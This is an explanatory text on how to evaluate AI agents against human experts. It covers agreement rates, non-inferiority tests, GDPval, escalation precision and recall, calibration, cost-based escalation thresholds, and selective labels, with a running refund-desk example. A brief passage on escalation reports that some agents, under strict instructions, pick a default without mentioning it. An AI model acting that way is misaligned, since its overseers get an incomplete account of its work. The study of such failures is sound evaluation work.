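An expert's mistakes limit how often an accurate agent can agree with that expert. If an expert is right in 90% of yes-or-no cases, an agent that never makes a mistake will agree with the expert 90% of the time. An agent that copied every decision, including the errors, would agree 100% of the time.

An agent can be more accurate than the experts who provide its reference answers and still fall well short of full agreement with them. Suppose that, on decisions with two options, an agent is right in 95% of cases and each expert in 90%, with unrelated errors. The agent and an expert agree when both are right (85.5% of cases) or both are wrong (0.5%), so their agreement is 86%. Reading that figure as accuracy would make the agent look worse than the expert. But two such experts would agree with each other in only 82% of cases, less often than the agent agrees with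 either of them. The agent's agreement rises to about 92% when it is scored against the majority answer of three experts.

Evaluators should judge the agent's agreement with experts against the experts' agreement with each other, and report both figures. In GDPval, professionals from the relevant occupation agreed with each other's gradings 71% of the time. Although 71% sounds poor in isolation, a grader that matched a professional on 71% of comparisons would be doing as well as another professional.

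Accuracy alone can be a misleading way to compare results from different tasks, because people agree with each other more on some tasks than on others. *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* (Calderon, Reichart and Dror, 2025) tested whether language models could replace human annotators, the people who label data for research. When the task was to name the relationship between two words from 16 options, Gemini 1.5 Pro matched the annotators' majority answer on only 39% of items but passed, because pairs of annotators agreed on only 33%. When the task was to compare two chatbot conversations, GPT-4o matched the majority answer on 68% and failed, although this task also had fewer examples per person, which makes passing harder.

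When an agent and an expert disagree, blind adjudication can establish who was right. Another expert, or a panel, sees both answers to each disputed case without knowing who gave which, and picks the correct one. If the agent is right in 95% of 1,000 cases and the expert in 90%, and they disagree on 140, the agent is right in 95 of those and the expert in 45. An adjudicator who never errs would find that the agent was right in 50 more cases than the expert, which makes it five percentage points more accurate across the 1,000.

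Real adjudicators also make mistakes. One who is right nine times in ten would judge the agent correct in 90 of the disputed cases and the expert correct in 50, which narrows the gap to 40. Adjudicators also never see the five cases in which the agent and the expert made the same mistake. Such cases are rare if errors are independent, but a convincing forged photograph could fool both repeatedly. The evaluator should therefore mix some agreed cases in with the disputed ones, which also makes it harder for adjudicators to assume that somebody must have been wrong.

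In GDPval, experts re-rated the comparisons GPT-5 had lost to a human, a step that resembles adjudication. In 23% of the new ratings, they judged the model's work better than the human's. Patwardhan and colleagues note that this roughly matches the disagreement they found between graders. This doesn't show that GPT-5's true score was higher, because the experts re-rated only its losses, and re-rating its wins would presumably have turned some of those into losses. The raters may also have known which work came from the model, because the rating categories identified it.

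Some disagreements have no correct resolution because the policy is unclear. If three experienced employees split over whether a scratched lid counts as damage, a majority vote doesn't establish which answer is correct, and marking the agent wrong would treat a flaw in the shop's policy as the agent's error. The shop would do better to report such cases separately and rewrite the policy. For some decisions, later events can provide a reference standard that doesn't depend on opinion.

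### Non-inferiority margins

A company that wants to replace or relieve its experts usually needs only an agent that is not much worse than they are. The evaluator can check this with a non-inferiority test. Before the comparison, the evaluator chooses a margin, the largest acceptable shortfall. The agent passes if the data, with allowance for chance, rule out a shortfall as large as the margin.

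Suppose a panel's answers serve as the reference standard for 1,000 requests. The agent is wrong on 50 and an employee on 40. Both are wrong on ten of the same requests, so only the agent is wrong on 40 and only the employee on 30. The agent's error rate is one percentage point higher, but with a sample this size the true difference could plausibly be as much as about 2.4 points (the upper limit of a one-sided 95% interval). The comparison therefore establishes non-inferiority at a margin of three points but not at a margin of two.

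Smaller studies are more likely to miss a real difference between agent and expert, so a finding of "no significant difference" does not prove that the two are equal, though evaluators sometimes treat it as proof. With only 100 requests and the same error rates, the difference would still not be significant, but the true gap could plausibly be over five points. The agent would fail a non-inferiority test at either margin, because passing requires evidence that the agent is not worse than the expert by more than the margin. Wrongly failing the agent is the safer mistake when its decisions affect people.

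The choice of margin matters as much as the data. A shop could set it by working out how many extra wrong refunds would cancel the savings in wages. That calculation is harder to defend when errors hurt people who don't share in the savings, and a separate, much smaller margin for serious errors would then be prudent.

### The Alternative Annotator Test

Calderon and colleagues turned this reasoning into a procedure they call the alt-test. It requires at least three human annotators to label the same sample, usually 50 to 100 items. The test leaves out one annotator at a time and determines whether the model's labels or that person's are closer to those of the remaining annotators.

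Suppose three employees, Ana, Ben and Chloe, each decide the same 100 refund requests without seeing the agent's answers. The evaluator compares the agent with Ana by checking, for each request, whose answer better matches Ben's and Chloe's. The agent and Ana match equally well on 85 requests, the agent matches better on 6, and Ana matches better on 9. Ties count for both, so the agent does at least as well as Ana on 91% of requests, and Ana does at least as well as the agent on 94%.

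The agent trails Ana by three points. Calderon and colleagues allow a margin because the model costs less, and suggest 20 points when the annotators are experts, 15 for skilled workers and 10 for crowd-workers. With 100 requests, the true deficit could plausibly be about nine points, so the agent clearly passes against Ana at a margin of 20 but would fail at five. The evaluator repeats the comparison for Ben and Chloe, correcting for running several tests at once. The agent passes overall if it passes against at least half of the annotators.

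In experiments with six models from 2024, nine of the ten datasets had at least one model that passed with at least one prompting method. Results also varied within datasets. On images of skin lesions, all the models tested passed on questions of colour but struggled with questions of shape, such as whether a lesion was asymmetrical. A shop should likewise test its agent separately on damaged goods and late deliveries, because an overall pass could hide a kind of case the agent handles badly.

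The margins need caution when the test is applied to decisions rather than to labelling research data. About 9% of requests at the refund desk should be refused. If Ana, Ben and Chloe always gave the correct answer, an agent that approved every request would trail each of them by about nine points and would pass at the 20-point margin recommended for experts. It would pass because it ties with them on the easy approvals, and such ties also inflate raw agreement.

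Something similar happened in Calderon and colleagues' own data, where human annotators rating the factual consistency of summaries gave the top score 89% of the time. Mistral-v3, one of the weaker models, also gave mostly top scores and did best on this question, although its ratings across the whole dataset barely correlated with the human ones. Calderon and colleagues provide a variant of their test that gives rare answers more weight. They also advise considering how serious mistakes would be when choosing the margin, and allow a pass mark above half of the annotators where the stakes are high.

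*AltRA-Test* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, 2026), a successor that shares several authors with the original, deals with the problem more directly. The test measures how much a panel of annotators agrees, replaces one person's answer with the model's on each item, and measures again. It uses Krippendorff's alpha, which corrects for chance as kappa does but can handle more than two judges. By default, the model may increase the panel's disagreement by at most 10%, so the margin shrinks as the humans agree more. If the agent that approves everything replaced one of three perfect employees on each item, the panel's alpha would fall from 1 to about 0.47. Because the employees had no disagreement to begin with, the margin would be zero and the agent would fail.

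The newer test also doesn't require the same people to label every item, a condition that 11 of its 20 datasets didn't meet. That suits a refund desk, where shifts change and no three employees see all the same requests. The evaluator still needs at least three human answers per item, and about 100 items are often enough.

Omar and colleagues tested 18 models, including several from 2026. With a standard prompt that asks for step-by-step reasoning, models passed in 71 of 201 model-dataset pairings (35%). With the best prompt for each pairing, they passed in 95 (47%). Every model passed on one set of restaurant reviews, but none passed on four other datasets, including one where the human annotators agreed almost perfectly. Gemini 3.1 Pro did best, passing on 16 of 20 datasets with at least one prompt.

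One dataset of images came with independent correct answers, so Omar and colleagues could check whether passing the test corresponded to being accurate. The human annotators were right 94% of the time. Of the nine combinations of model and prompt that were at least as accurate as the humans, eight passed, and none of the 36 less accurate ones did. This is good evidence for the test on simple image labels, but weaker evidence for using it on contested judgements, which have no correct answers.

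Neither version can make up for poor annotators. A company could have three untrained temporary workers label the cases and then announce that its agent matches human performance, so Calderon and colleagues insist that evaluators describe the annotators and report how well they agreed. Omar and colleagues recommend running their test only when human agreement reaches an alpha of at least 0.2, because in their simulations a model answering at random began to pass once alpha fell below 0.1. If only one true expert is available, a variant of the alt-test treats that person's answers as correct and tests whether the agent or a group of less qualified workers comes closer to them.

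### Blinded grading of professional work: GDPval

Many agents produce spreadsheets, legal memos or presentations rather than yes-or-no answers, so their work can't be scored by checking whether it exactly matches an expert's. GDPval uses pairwise comparison instead. Professionals from 44 occupations, with at least four years' experience and an average of 14, wrote tasks based on their own jobs. For the 220 tasks in the public set, other experts from the same occupation received the request, its reference files and two or more unlabelled pieces of work, one of them by a human professional, and ranked the work. The score is the share of comparisons with the professional's work that the model wins or ties.

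Each model attempted every task three times, and three graders judged each attempt, which gives 1,980 comparisons per model. Each comparison took over an hour on average. Patwardhan and colleagues removed the models' names from the files but left style and content alone, so the blinding was imperfect. OpenAI's models often used em dashes, Claude tended to write in the first person, and Grok sometimes referred to itself by name. Graders who recognised an AI's work could have marked it up or down for that reason.

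In the original results of October 2025, Claude Opus 4.1 scored highest, winning or tying 47.6% of the time. Several models have since passed 50%, and the best in the benchmark's updated results reached about 74%. A score above 50% means experts in the field usually found the model's work at least as good as a colleague's. The score isn't an accuracy rate, because both pieces of work may contain errors and graders also considered layout and style, on which Claude did particularly well.

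Patwardhan and colleagues also estimated how much time a model with a given score would save. Professionals took 404 minutes on average to do a task and 109 minutes to review a model's attempt. If a professional tries the model once and redoes the work whenever the attempt isn't good enough, they spend the review time on every task, so the model saves time only if it succeeds in more than about 27% of tasks. By this calculation, GPT-4o, with a win rate of 12.5%, would have slowed professionals down, and GPT-5, at 39%, would have made them 1.12 times as fast. The estimate assumes that the professional recognises every bad attempt. It also leaves out the harm from catastrophic mistakes, so it probably makes the weaker models look better than they would be in practice.

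Expert graders are expensive, so some evaluators use AI judges instead. OpenAI's automated grader agreed with human experts on 66% of comparisons, while experts agreed with one another on 71%, and Patwardhan and colleagues don't consider it a full substitute. *Joules-to-GDP* (2026), a study of the energy that AI work consumes, used Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite to judge GDPval tasks blind. It agreed with human experts on 23 of 32 comparisons, or 72%. This is close to the rate between experts, but with only 32 comparisons the true rate could be anywhere from about 55% to 84%. Three AI judges agreed with one another 72% to 77% of the time, but this isn't evidence that they were right, because models may share the same preferences.

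Newer published scores often leave out the human expert. In July 2026, OpenAI's *GPT‑5.6* (2026) reported results on GDPval-AA, a version of the benchmark that appears in Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking*, as Elo ratings. These ratings rank models by their results against each other. Claude Fable 5 had 1,759.6 points and GPT-5.6 Sol had 1,747.8. Under the standard Elo formula, a gap of 12 points means that the higher-rated model would win about 52% of their encounters. The older GPT-5.5 had 1,493.7 points, so progress within a few months was large. But because the ratings include no human professionals, a company can't use them to compare either model with its own staff.

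Even a score with a human baseline covers a limited part of professional work. GDPval's tasks are fully specified and need no conversation, proprietary software or unwritten knowledge of the workplace. OpenAI's *The demand for frontier intelligence* (2026) offers some evidence on whether GDPval results carry over to offices. It links larger gains on the benchmark to faster growth in businesses' use of OpenAI's most capable models. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Says Business Requests to Frontier Reasoning Models Tripled in Seven Months* (2026), the correlation was 0.34 across 19 kinds of department, which could easily be due to chance with so few departments. Heavier use would also be weak evidence of good decisions, so a company considering an agent for its refund desk would learn more by testing it on 100 of the company's own refund requests and comparing its decisions with those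 of three employees who haven't seen its answers.

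## Checking whether the agent asks for help at the right moments

An agent that hands its hardest cases to a human makes fewer mistakes on the rest, so it can look more accurate than an equally capable agent that answers everything. A report therefore has to give an agent's accuracy together with its coverage, the share of cases it decides without escalating. The refund agent has 100% coverage and is right on 95% of requests. An agent that escalated every request would have zero coverage and, as *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) notes, an undefined error rate, because it would have decided nothing.

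### The risk-coverage curve

Suppose the refund agent states its confidence in each of its 10,000 decisions, and the shop scores them against the reference standard.

| Stated confidence | Requests | Wrong decisions | Actual accuracy |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 99% | 6,000 | 60 | 99% |
| 98% | 2,000 | 60 | 97% |
| 97% | 1,200 | 60 | 95% |
| Below 97% (80% on average) | 800 | 320 | 60% |

To draw a risk-coverage curve, the evaluator picks a confidence threshold, treats every case below it as escalated and calculates the error rate on the rest. Each threshold gives one point on the curve.

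| The agent escalates | Coverage | Error rate on the rest |
|---|---:|---:|
| Nothing | 100% | 5.0% |
| Requests below 97% | 92% | 2.0% |
| Requests at 97% or below | 80% | 1.5% |
| Requests at 98% or below | 60% | 1.0% |

Most of the improvement comes from the first 800 escalations. If the agent's confidence were unrelated to its accuracy, the error rate would stay near 5% no matter how many requests it escalated.

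A fair comparison of error rates uses the same coverage for each agent, as *Strong yet Controllable LLM Abstention without Learning to Abstain* (2026) does. The refund agent has an error rate of 2.0% at 92% coverage and 1.0% at 60%. A rival agent with an error rate of 1.2% at 60% coverage would therefore be less accurate than the refund agent at the same coverage, even though 1.2% is lower than 2.0%. Error rates at the low-coverage end of the curve need caution because few decisions remain there. *Explicit Abstention Knobs for Predictable Reliability in Video Question Answering* (2026) advises against interpreting an error rate from fewer than 50 accepted answers.

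### Escalation precision and recall

Escalation precision is the share of escalations that were needed. Escalation recall is the share of cases needing a human that the agent escalated. At the refund desk, a case needs a human if the agent's answer would be wrong. When the agent escalates the 800 requests below 97%, 320 of them need a human, so precision is 40%. The agent would get 500 requests wrong in total, so recall is 64%. Escalating the requests at 97% as well raises recall to 76% but lowers precision to 19%.

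The shop can calculate precision from the escalated cases alone. Recall also depends on the 180 wrong decisions among the 9,200 requests that the agent didn't escalate, which nobody has reviewed. To estimate their number, the shop needs experts to score a random sample of the 9,200 requests. If they check 920 and find 18 errors, the estimate is 180 missed cases, but with so few errors in the sample, the true recall could plausibly be anywhere from 53% to 75%.

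A test can avoid this search by building in the need for help. *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* (Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues, 2026) removes, obscures or contradicts three to five pieces of information in each of 300 programming and database tasks. The gaps emerge only as the agent works, and it can ask a simulated colleague, who answers only questions that target a gap. Precision is the share of the agent's questions that target a gap, and recall is the share of gaps it resolves. These measures also expose lucky guesses, which would count as correct decisions at the refund desk.

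Trinh and colleagues combine precision and recall into Ask-F1, their harmonic mean, which is low if either one is low. An agent that resolves four of five gaps by asking 50 questions, only 8% of them relevant, scores 14.5%. In their April 2026 results for database tasks, 55% of GPT-5.3-Codex's questions were relevant, but it resolved only 14% of the gaps. Claude Opus 4.6 had similar precision and resolved 61% of the gaps. The four models tested solved 86% to 91% of these tasks within three attempts when given all the information, but only 5% to 39% when they had to ask for what was missing.

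Agents have improved greatly since then. On Scale Labs' *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* leaderboard in December 2026, Muse Wonder 1.0 scored about 80% and Claude Fable 5.2 about 77%, compared with about 10% for GPT-5.4. Agents can rarely solve a task without resolving every gap, so the newer ones must have much higher recall. Their success rates don't measure how many needless questions they asked.

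### Whether the agent knows when it will fail

An agent is well calibrated if it is right as often as its stated confidence implies, for example on about 90 of every 100 decisions it makes at 90% confidence. Evaluators can test this by grouping scored decisions by stated confidence and comparing each group's average confidence with its accuracy. The refund agent is right about 99% of the time when it states 99% confidence, but on the hardest 800 requests its average confidence is 20 percentage points higher than its accuracy.

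Expected calibration error (ECE) averages these gaps, weighted by the number of cases in each group. For the refund agent, the ECE is only about two percentage points, because the 800 badly judged requests are 8% of the total. An evaluator should therefore publish the gap for each group, especially near the escalation threshold.

Calibrated confidence scores aren't always useful for choosing what to escalate. An agent that is right on 95% of refund requests and states 95% confidence on every one is perfectly calibrated, but its scores don't help anyone choose which requests to check. The usual measure of how well confidence separates successes from failures is AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen success has a higher confidence score than a randomly chosen failure. A value of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect.

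*Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (Kaddour, Patel and colleagues, 2026) tested both properties on 100 difficult programming tasks. After an agent wrote a solution, a second agent running on the same model inspected the solution and estimated the chance that it was correct.

| Model | Average estimate | Actual success | AUROC |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 73% | 35% | 0.58 |
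| Gemini 3 Pro | 77% | 22% | 0.51 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 61% | 27% | 0.55 |

Telling the second agent to look for bugs reduced its overconfidence. But with GPT, the estimates fell about equally for good and bad solutions, so the instruction improved calibration without improving ranking. A company could get the same benefit by replacing each stated confidence level with the accuracy it has measured at that level. This correction can't fix a poor ranking, because it keeps the cases in the same order.

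Some later models are still overconfident. In *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026), GPT-5.6 Sol was about 98% confident in answers that were right about 82% of the time. Claude Fable 5 was close to calibrated but became mildly overconfident when the evidence was buried among other material. The training that turns a raw language model into a usable product may be one cause. *Large Language Model Failures from Hallucination to Homogenization* (2026) argues that models are often well calibrated before this training and can lose calibration during it.

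Smaller models seem to be worse at predicting their own success. In *Blind Spots*, Suvarna, Desai and Elgohary (2026) asked models to estimate their chance of success on command-line tasks before starting. GLM-5.2 was overconfident by 13 to 15 percentage points, and two small models by 22 to 41. On one of the two benchmarks, GLM-5.2 had a Brier score of 0.21 and the small models 0.30 to 0.40. The Brier score is the average squared gap between the prediction and the result (1 for success, 0 for failure), so lower is better. The small models did worse than if they had always predicted 50%, which would score 0.25.

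When the agent states its confidence also matters. Li, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Last Step Matters*, had five models research difficult questions and state their confidence at every step. Confidence at the last step separated right answers from wrong ones well, with an average AUROC of 0.85, but halfway through the AUROC was no higher than 0.60. Confidence at the halfway point often concerned a line of search that the agent later dropped for another. Kaddour and colleagues found a similar weakness midway through programming tasks, where confidence usually fell as work continued, whether or not the agent went on to succeed.

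A refund agent can wait for its final confidence before asking for help, because no money moves until it makes its refund decision. An agent that might delete files halfway through a task can't wait that long, so it needs fixed rules about which actions require approval. Training may eventually make early confidence more reliable. In *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?*, Hathidara (2026) rewarded a small agent for confidence that matched the final result of each task, which cut its expected calibration error (ECE) from 0.42 to below 0.12. The agent learned to recognise from the first step which tasks it would fail, but still had trouble telling good attempts at the same task from bad ones.

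### Deriving the threshold from costs

Suppose a review costs the shop $2 and a wrong decision costs $50. If the agent's answer has a probability p of being wrong, letting it stand costs $50 × p on average. A perfect reviewer would remove that cost for $2, so the agent should escalate when 50p > 2, or p > 4%. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju (2026) prove in *Act or Escalate?* that this is the only threshold that minimises expected cost if the agent is calibrated, and that consistent overconfidence or underconfidence raises the cost.

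The shop's attentive reviewer overrides only 80% of the agent's wrong answers (s = 0.80), along with 2% of its right ones (f = 0.02). If the agent passes on its proposed answer with the case, the final decision is wrong with probability 0.2p + 0.02(1 − p). Review therefore lowers the chance of error by 0.8p − 0.02(1 − p), and each percentage point is worth 50 cents. It pays for itself when

0.8p − 0.02(1 − p) > 2 ÷ 50 = 0.04

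which simplifies to 0.82p > 0.06, or p > 7.3%. In general, the threshold is (review cost ÷ error cost + f) ÷ (s + f).

Even if reviews were free, they would help only when the error rate was above 2.4%. The agent's approvals have an error rate of about 2.2%, so reviewing them all did more harm than good.

The agent should clearly escalate the 800 requests below 97% confidence, because it gets 40% of them wrong. Whether it should also escalate the 1,200 requests at 97%, where it gets 5% wrong, depends on the reviewer. Reviewing those 1,200 costs $2,400. A perfect reviewer would prevent 60 errors, worth $3,000, but the attentive reviewer would prevent only a net 25 or so, worth about $1,260. If the attentive reviewer checks just the 800, about 254 wrong decisions remain, compared with 290 if the same reviewer checks all 10,000. These calculations assume that the reviewer is as good on hard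 cases as on easy ones.

The threshold also shows that escalation can be worthwhile even when its precision is low. With a perfect reviewer, the shop gains from reviewing a group of cases even if only one in 20 needs review. Ask-F1 gives precision and recall equal weight, so it would undervalue an agent that escalates freely when errors are this expensive.

Models don't reliably work out on their own how high the expected accuracy should be before they act instead of asking for help. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju gave eight models decisions such as predicting whether a hotel guest would cancel, and told them what accuracy to expect in each kind of case. GPT-5-mini became more likely to act than to escalate at an expected accuracy of about 53%, and GPT-5-nano, from the same family, at about 91%. Telling Qwen3.5-9B that an error was four times as bad as an escalation barely improved its choices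 unless it also reasoned at length before choosing.

*Language models seek help despite guaranteed score losses in question answering* (You, Jia and colleagues, 2026) tested models on a task where consulting an expert was always a mistake, because the penalty was so high that even a correct expert answer scored less than a wrong answer given alone. All seven models still asked for help, in 21% to 94% of trials. In a separate task, a simple rule applied outside the model compared the expected scores and chose better than each of eight models. The rule worked about as well with a model's average accuracy as with its confidence in each question, so the gain came from accounting for the penalties rather than from spotting the hard questions. A shop can also have ordinary software apply the threshold instead of leaving the choice to the agent.

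### How escalation goes wrong

Needless questions use up the reviewer's time. In Li, Cao and colleagues' *PersonaCUABench* (2026), nine models carried out web tasks for simulated users, and only 24% of their 609 questions concerned a requirement the user had left out. *Ambig-DS* (2026) includes data-science tasks that already contain everything the agent needs, so any question is unnecessary. On one set of these tasks, when Claude Haiku 4.5's instructions allowed it to ask freely, 88% of its questions were about style. Stricter instructions can make an agent ask too little. Under them, GPT-5.4 asked nothing on tasks that omitted the measure of success, and agents that don't ask in this situation tend to pick a default without mentioning it. A test therefore needs both complete and incomplete tasks. On another set, Gemini 3.1 Pro asked questions on 94% of the incomplete tasks and none of the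 complete ones.

An escalation may also arrive when nobody can answer it. If the refund agent escalates a request at two in the morning and the system approves it automatically after an hour, the log shows an escalation although no human made a decision. Escalation recall should count only cases that a person judged, and the log should record the waiting time and anything the agent did meanwhile. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (Wang, Liu and Wang, 2026) models several agents that share one intermittently available person. An agent with other work may benefit from asking early, because it can continue that work while it waits, but each question can delay a more urgent one from another agent. In simulations, the paper's method for coordinating questions cut costs by 18% to 31% on average compared with three standard rules for when to ask.

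Late escalation can reduce service quality even when a human is present. *Agentic AI and Human-in-the-Loop Interventions* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) studied 680,676 customer service chats at Alibaba, where some workers supervised an AI agent. Workers preserved service quality when the system handed over a problem beyond the agent's ability, but they did less well and sent fewer messages when it handed over a customer who was already frustrated. The experiment assigned workers at random, but not the types of escalation, so the customers, rather than the delay, may explain part of the difference. Still, a refund desk should record whether a customer had complained before the agent escalated.

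Finally, a company can tune an agent to escalate less. *HiL-Dynamics* (Trinh, Luu and colleagues, 2026) found that the software around some coding agents strongly discouraged questions once work had begun. New instructions and an additional tool for asking raised the success of OpenAI's Codex on incomplete tasks from 7% to 53%, and that of Claude Code from 3% to 15%. Instructions could presumably also make an agent ask less often.

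The shop can have good reasons to escalate fewer requests. If a staff shortage raises the cost of a review from $2 to $5, the refund desk's threshold for escalating rises from 7.3% to 14.6%. But suppose the shop simply halves the number of escalations to 400, and 200 of those need a human. Precision rises from 40% to 50% and the reviewer's workload halves, but recall falls from 64% to 40% and 120 more wrong decisions go unreviewed. The shop can detect such a change by running each new version of the agent on the same set of scored requests, including ones that earlier versions failed to escalate.

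## Relating decisions to what happened afterwards

Experts can judge whether a refund agent follows the shop's policy, but the shop also wants to know whether the decisions led to good results. To find out, it has to link each decision to a later event, such as an inspection of the returned goods. Simply comparing decisions with these events can give badly wrong results, because the decision often determines which events the shop can observe.

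### Choosing an outcome

A useful outcome measure closely reflects the goal, is available soon enough to act on, and is hard to improve without making better decisions. The table compares four possible measures for the refund desk.

| Outcome | Closeness to the goal | When the shop knows | How it can improve without better decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customer's rating of the conversation | Low: reflects whether the customer got the money | Within a day | Approve everything |
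| Customer disputes the charge with the bank | Medium: catches some wrong refusals | After weeks or months | Approve everything |
| Inspection of the returned goods | High: shows whether the claim was true | Within 60 days | Refuse every doubtful request |
| Customer buys again | High, if the shop's goal is loyalty | After a year | Approve everything, or hold a sale |

Ratings arrive first, but an agent that approved every request would probably get the best ones. An agent that refuses everyone it doubts will look good on inspections, because fewer false claims reach the inspectors. A shop that tracks both disputes and inspections can detect either fault, since an agent that is too generous will do worse on inspections and one that is too strict will do worse on disputes.

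Judging decisions too early causes another error. In *Counterfactual Evaluation of Machine Learning Models*, a talk on fraud detection at the payment company Stripe, Manapat explains that a cardholder may take from a week to two months to notice and dispute a fraudulent payment. In Manapat's example, a model built at the end of December therefore uses payments only up to the end of October. A shop that scored last week's approvals today would count most of the false claims as honest.

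### Why a good decision can turn out badly

Outcomes also depend partly on luck. Suppose that 100 requests each have a 5% chance of being fraudulent, given everything the agent could know. If a wrong refusal is as harmful as a wrong approval, the agent should approve them all, and about five will turn out fraudulent. A manager who looked only at those five would count five mistakes, even though the agent made the right decision each time.

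Helzner (2026), in *Sensitivity to Subjective Expected Utility Maximization*, argues that outcomes directly measure the quality of decisions only under strong assumptions, such as that the decision maker has the right incentives and enough information to learn the true probabilities. Helzner could assume neither in an experiment where language models sorted insurance claims, so the experiment tested whether the models' choices responded consistently to probabilities and stakes. This test does not require knowing the outcomes, but an agent can pass it with mistaken beliefs about which claims are genuine.

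Luck matters less over many cases. If an agent approves 1,000 requests that it rates as having a 5% risk of fraud, and 150 prove fraudulent, its risk estimates are almost certainly badly calibrated. Outcomes are therefore better evidence about how an agent generally decides than about any single decision.

### The correlation between two yes-or-no variables

Suppose for now that fraud is the only ground for refusal and that the shop eventually learns the truth about all 10,000 requests. In that case, the agent's 300 wrong refusals went to honest customers, and its 200 wrong approvals led the shop to pay false claims.

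| | Fraudulent | Honest | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Agent refused | 700 (a) | 300 (b) | 1,000 |
| Agent approved | 200 (c) | 8,800 (d) | 9,000 |
| Total | 900 | 9,100 | 10,000 |

The phi coefficient measures how closely two yes-or-no variables go together. It equals the ordinary correlation coefficient when "yes" counts as 1 and "no" as 0:

phi = (ad − bc) ÷ √[(a + b)(c + d)(a + c)(b + d)]

For the refund agent, the numerator is 700 × 8,800 − 300 × 200 = 6,100,000 and the denominator is the square root of 1,000 × 9,000 × 900 × 9,100, or about 8,585,000, so phi is about 0.71. Phi would be 1 if the agent refused every false claim and nothing else, 0 if refused and approved requests were equally likely to be fraudulent, and negative if the agent refused honest customers at a higher rate than dishonest ones.

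Phi differs from the percentage of correct decisions, which is 95% here. It also can't always reach 1. An agent that refuses 1,000 requests when only 900 are fraudulent must refuse at least 100 legitimate ones, so its phi cannot exceed 0.94.

Like kappa, phi depends on how common each answer is. The refund agent refuses about 78% of false claims and 3.3% of honest ones. If it kept those rates at a shop where only 1% of requests were fraudulent, phi would fall to 0.38. Phi also doesn't reflect how serious each kind of error is, so it too should be reported with the four counts.

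### Selective labels

In practice, the shop inspects goods only after it has agreed to pay. A refused customer keeps the goods, so the shop never learns whether the claim was true. This is called the selective labels problem, in which the decision determines which outcomes can be observed. The shop knows that 200 of the 9,000 claims it approved were fraudulent, but it can't tell which of the 1,000 claims it refused were fraudulent.

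The correlation (phi) can't be computed from the approvals alone, because they all have the same decision and the formula would divide zero by zero. The missing cells could hold between 0 and 1,000 false claims, so phi could be anywhere from −0.05 to 0.90.

Measuring only the approved requests is misleading because it leaves out the honest customers the agent refused. About 98% of the approved customers were honest, but an agent that approved only the 1,000 safest requests might reach 100% while refusing 8,100 honest customers.

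*Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* (2026) uses a small mathematical example to show how training a model only on data from accepted applicants can go wrong. The model accepts only one kind of applicant, and every accepted applicant turns out well. The data therefore contain no failures, so the version of the model that predicts success most strongly always looks best.

The same gap can damage a working system when its owner updates it. Manapat describes how Stripe rebuilt a fraud model after a year, with the same method, the same features and as much data, and the new model performed much worse. The earlier model had been blocking the most suspicious payments, so the new one learned from data that lacked much of the obvious fraud. Manapat says that changes in fraudsters' behaviour did not explain so large a drop. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems*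 (2025) finds this problem of missing data in many fields where earlier decisions screened people in or out.

### Paying a random sample of refused requests

The shop can fill the gap by paying some refused requests anyway. It picks 100 of the 1,000 refused requests at random, pays them and inspects the goods. If 70 prove fraudulent and 30 honest, the shop can estimate that 700 of the 1,000 were fraudulent and 300 honest. That completes the table and gives a phi of 0.71. Because the sample is small, the true number of wrong refusals could plausibly be from about 220 to 390, which would give a phi from 0.76 to 0.65.

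At the earlier figure of $50 per wrong decision, the 70 false claims cost the shop $3,500. The other 30 payments go to customers who should have been paid in the first place.

Each paid refusal counts as ten refusals, because it had a one-in-ten chance of being selected. In general, an observed case gets a weight of 1 divided by its probability of being observed. Approved requests have a weight of 1, since the shop sees the outcome of every one.

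Manapat works through the same calculation for payments, using invented numbers. A system would block 100,000 of a million payments but lets a random 5% of them through, and 4,000 of those 5,000 prove fraudulent. With a weight of 20 each, the 4,000 represent 80,000 fraudulent payments. Another 10,000 fraudulent payments were among the 900,000 the system would not block, so it catches 80,000 of 90,000, or 89%.

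The probability can vary by case. Manapat recommends letting more payments through near the blocking threshold, where the model is least sure, and almost none where fraud is nearly certain. At the refund desk, the shop could pay 20% of the 400 requests the agent was least confident about refusing and 5% of the other 600 it refused.

| Refusals | Paid at random | Proved honest | Weight | Estimated wrong refusals |
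|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 400 with low confidence | 80 | 48 | 5 | 240 |
| 600 with high confidence | 30 | 3 | 20 | 60 |
| Total | 110 | 51 | | 300 |

Without the weights, the estimated share of wrong refusals would be 46% (51 honest customers out of 110) instead of 30%. In this example, the uneven sample also means paying 59 false claims instead of 70, and it gives a slightly more precise estimate. But large weights are risky because one more honest customer among the 30 high-confidence cases would add 20 wrong refusals to the estimate.

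The method works only if every refused request has some chance of payment. If the shop never pays claims above $500, it learns nothing about its refusals of those claims, and weighting cannot correct for that. The system has to record each probability when it makes the draw, and employees must not choose which requests to pay. The shop should also keep the draw secret, since a fraudster who knew that one in ten refused claims is paid might submit more claims.

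### When random release would do harm

Deciding cases at random to check predictions is defensible only where the possible harm is small and reversible, and doesn't fall on people who have no say. A shop that grants refunds at random pays for the experiment itself, but a court that released dangerous suspects at random would put other people at risk.

Investigators can sometimes find out whether a decision was right without changing it. The U.S. Department of Labor's *Benefit Accuracy Measurement Methodology and Program Description* explains how states do this for unemployment benefits. They draw random samples of paid and denied claims, including 150 for each of three types of denial, and trained investigators rebuild each case from verified facts. The states then weight the results to represent all claims. A shop could also ask a sample of the customers it refused to send in their goods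 for inspection.

However, people whose claims were denied may have little reason to help investigators. In the 2024 figures, investigators completed 41% to 56% of denied cases, depending on the type, without interviewing the claimant, compared with 19% of paid cases.

In other situations, no investigation can recover the missing outcome. In *Learning Under Treatment-Induced Label Indeterminacy with Expert Annotations of Counterfactual Outcomes*, Shen, Huang and colleagues (2026) studied 2,497 cardiac arrest patients. For 1,429 of them, doctors had withdrawn or limited life-sustaining treatment, or another fatal condition had intervened, so nobody can know whether they would have recovered with continued care. Earlier researchers often counted such patients as having had no chance of recovery. A model trained on that assumption largely learns to predict when doctors stop treatment rather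 than which patients could recover.

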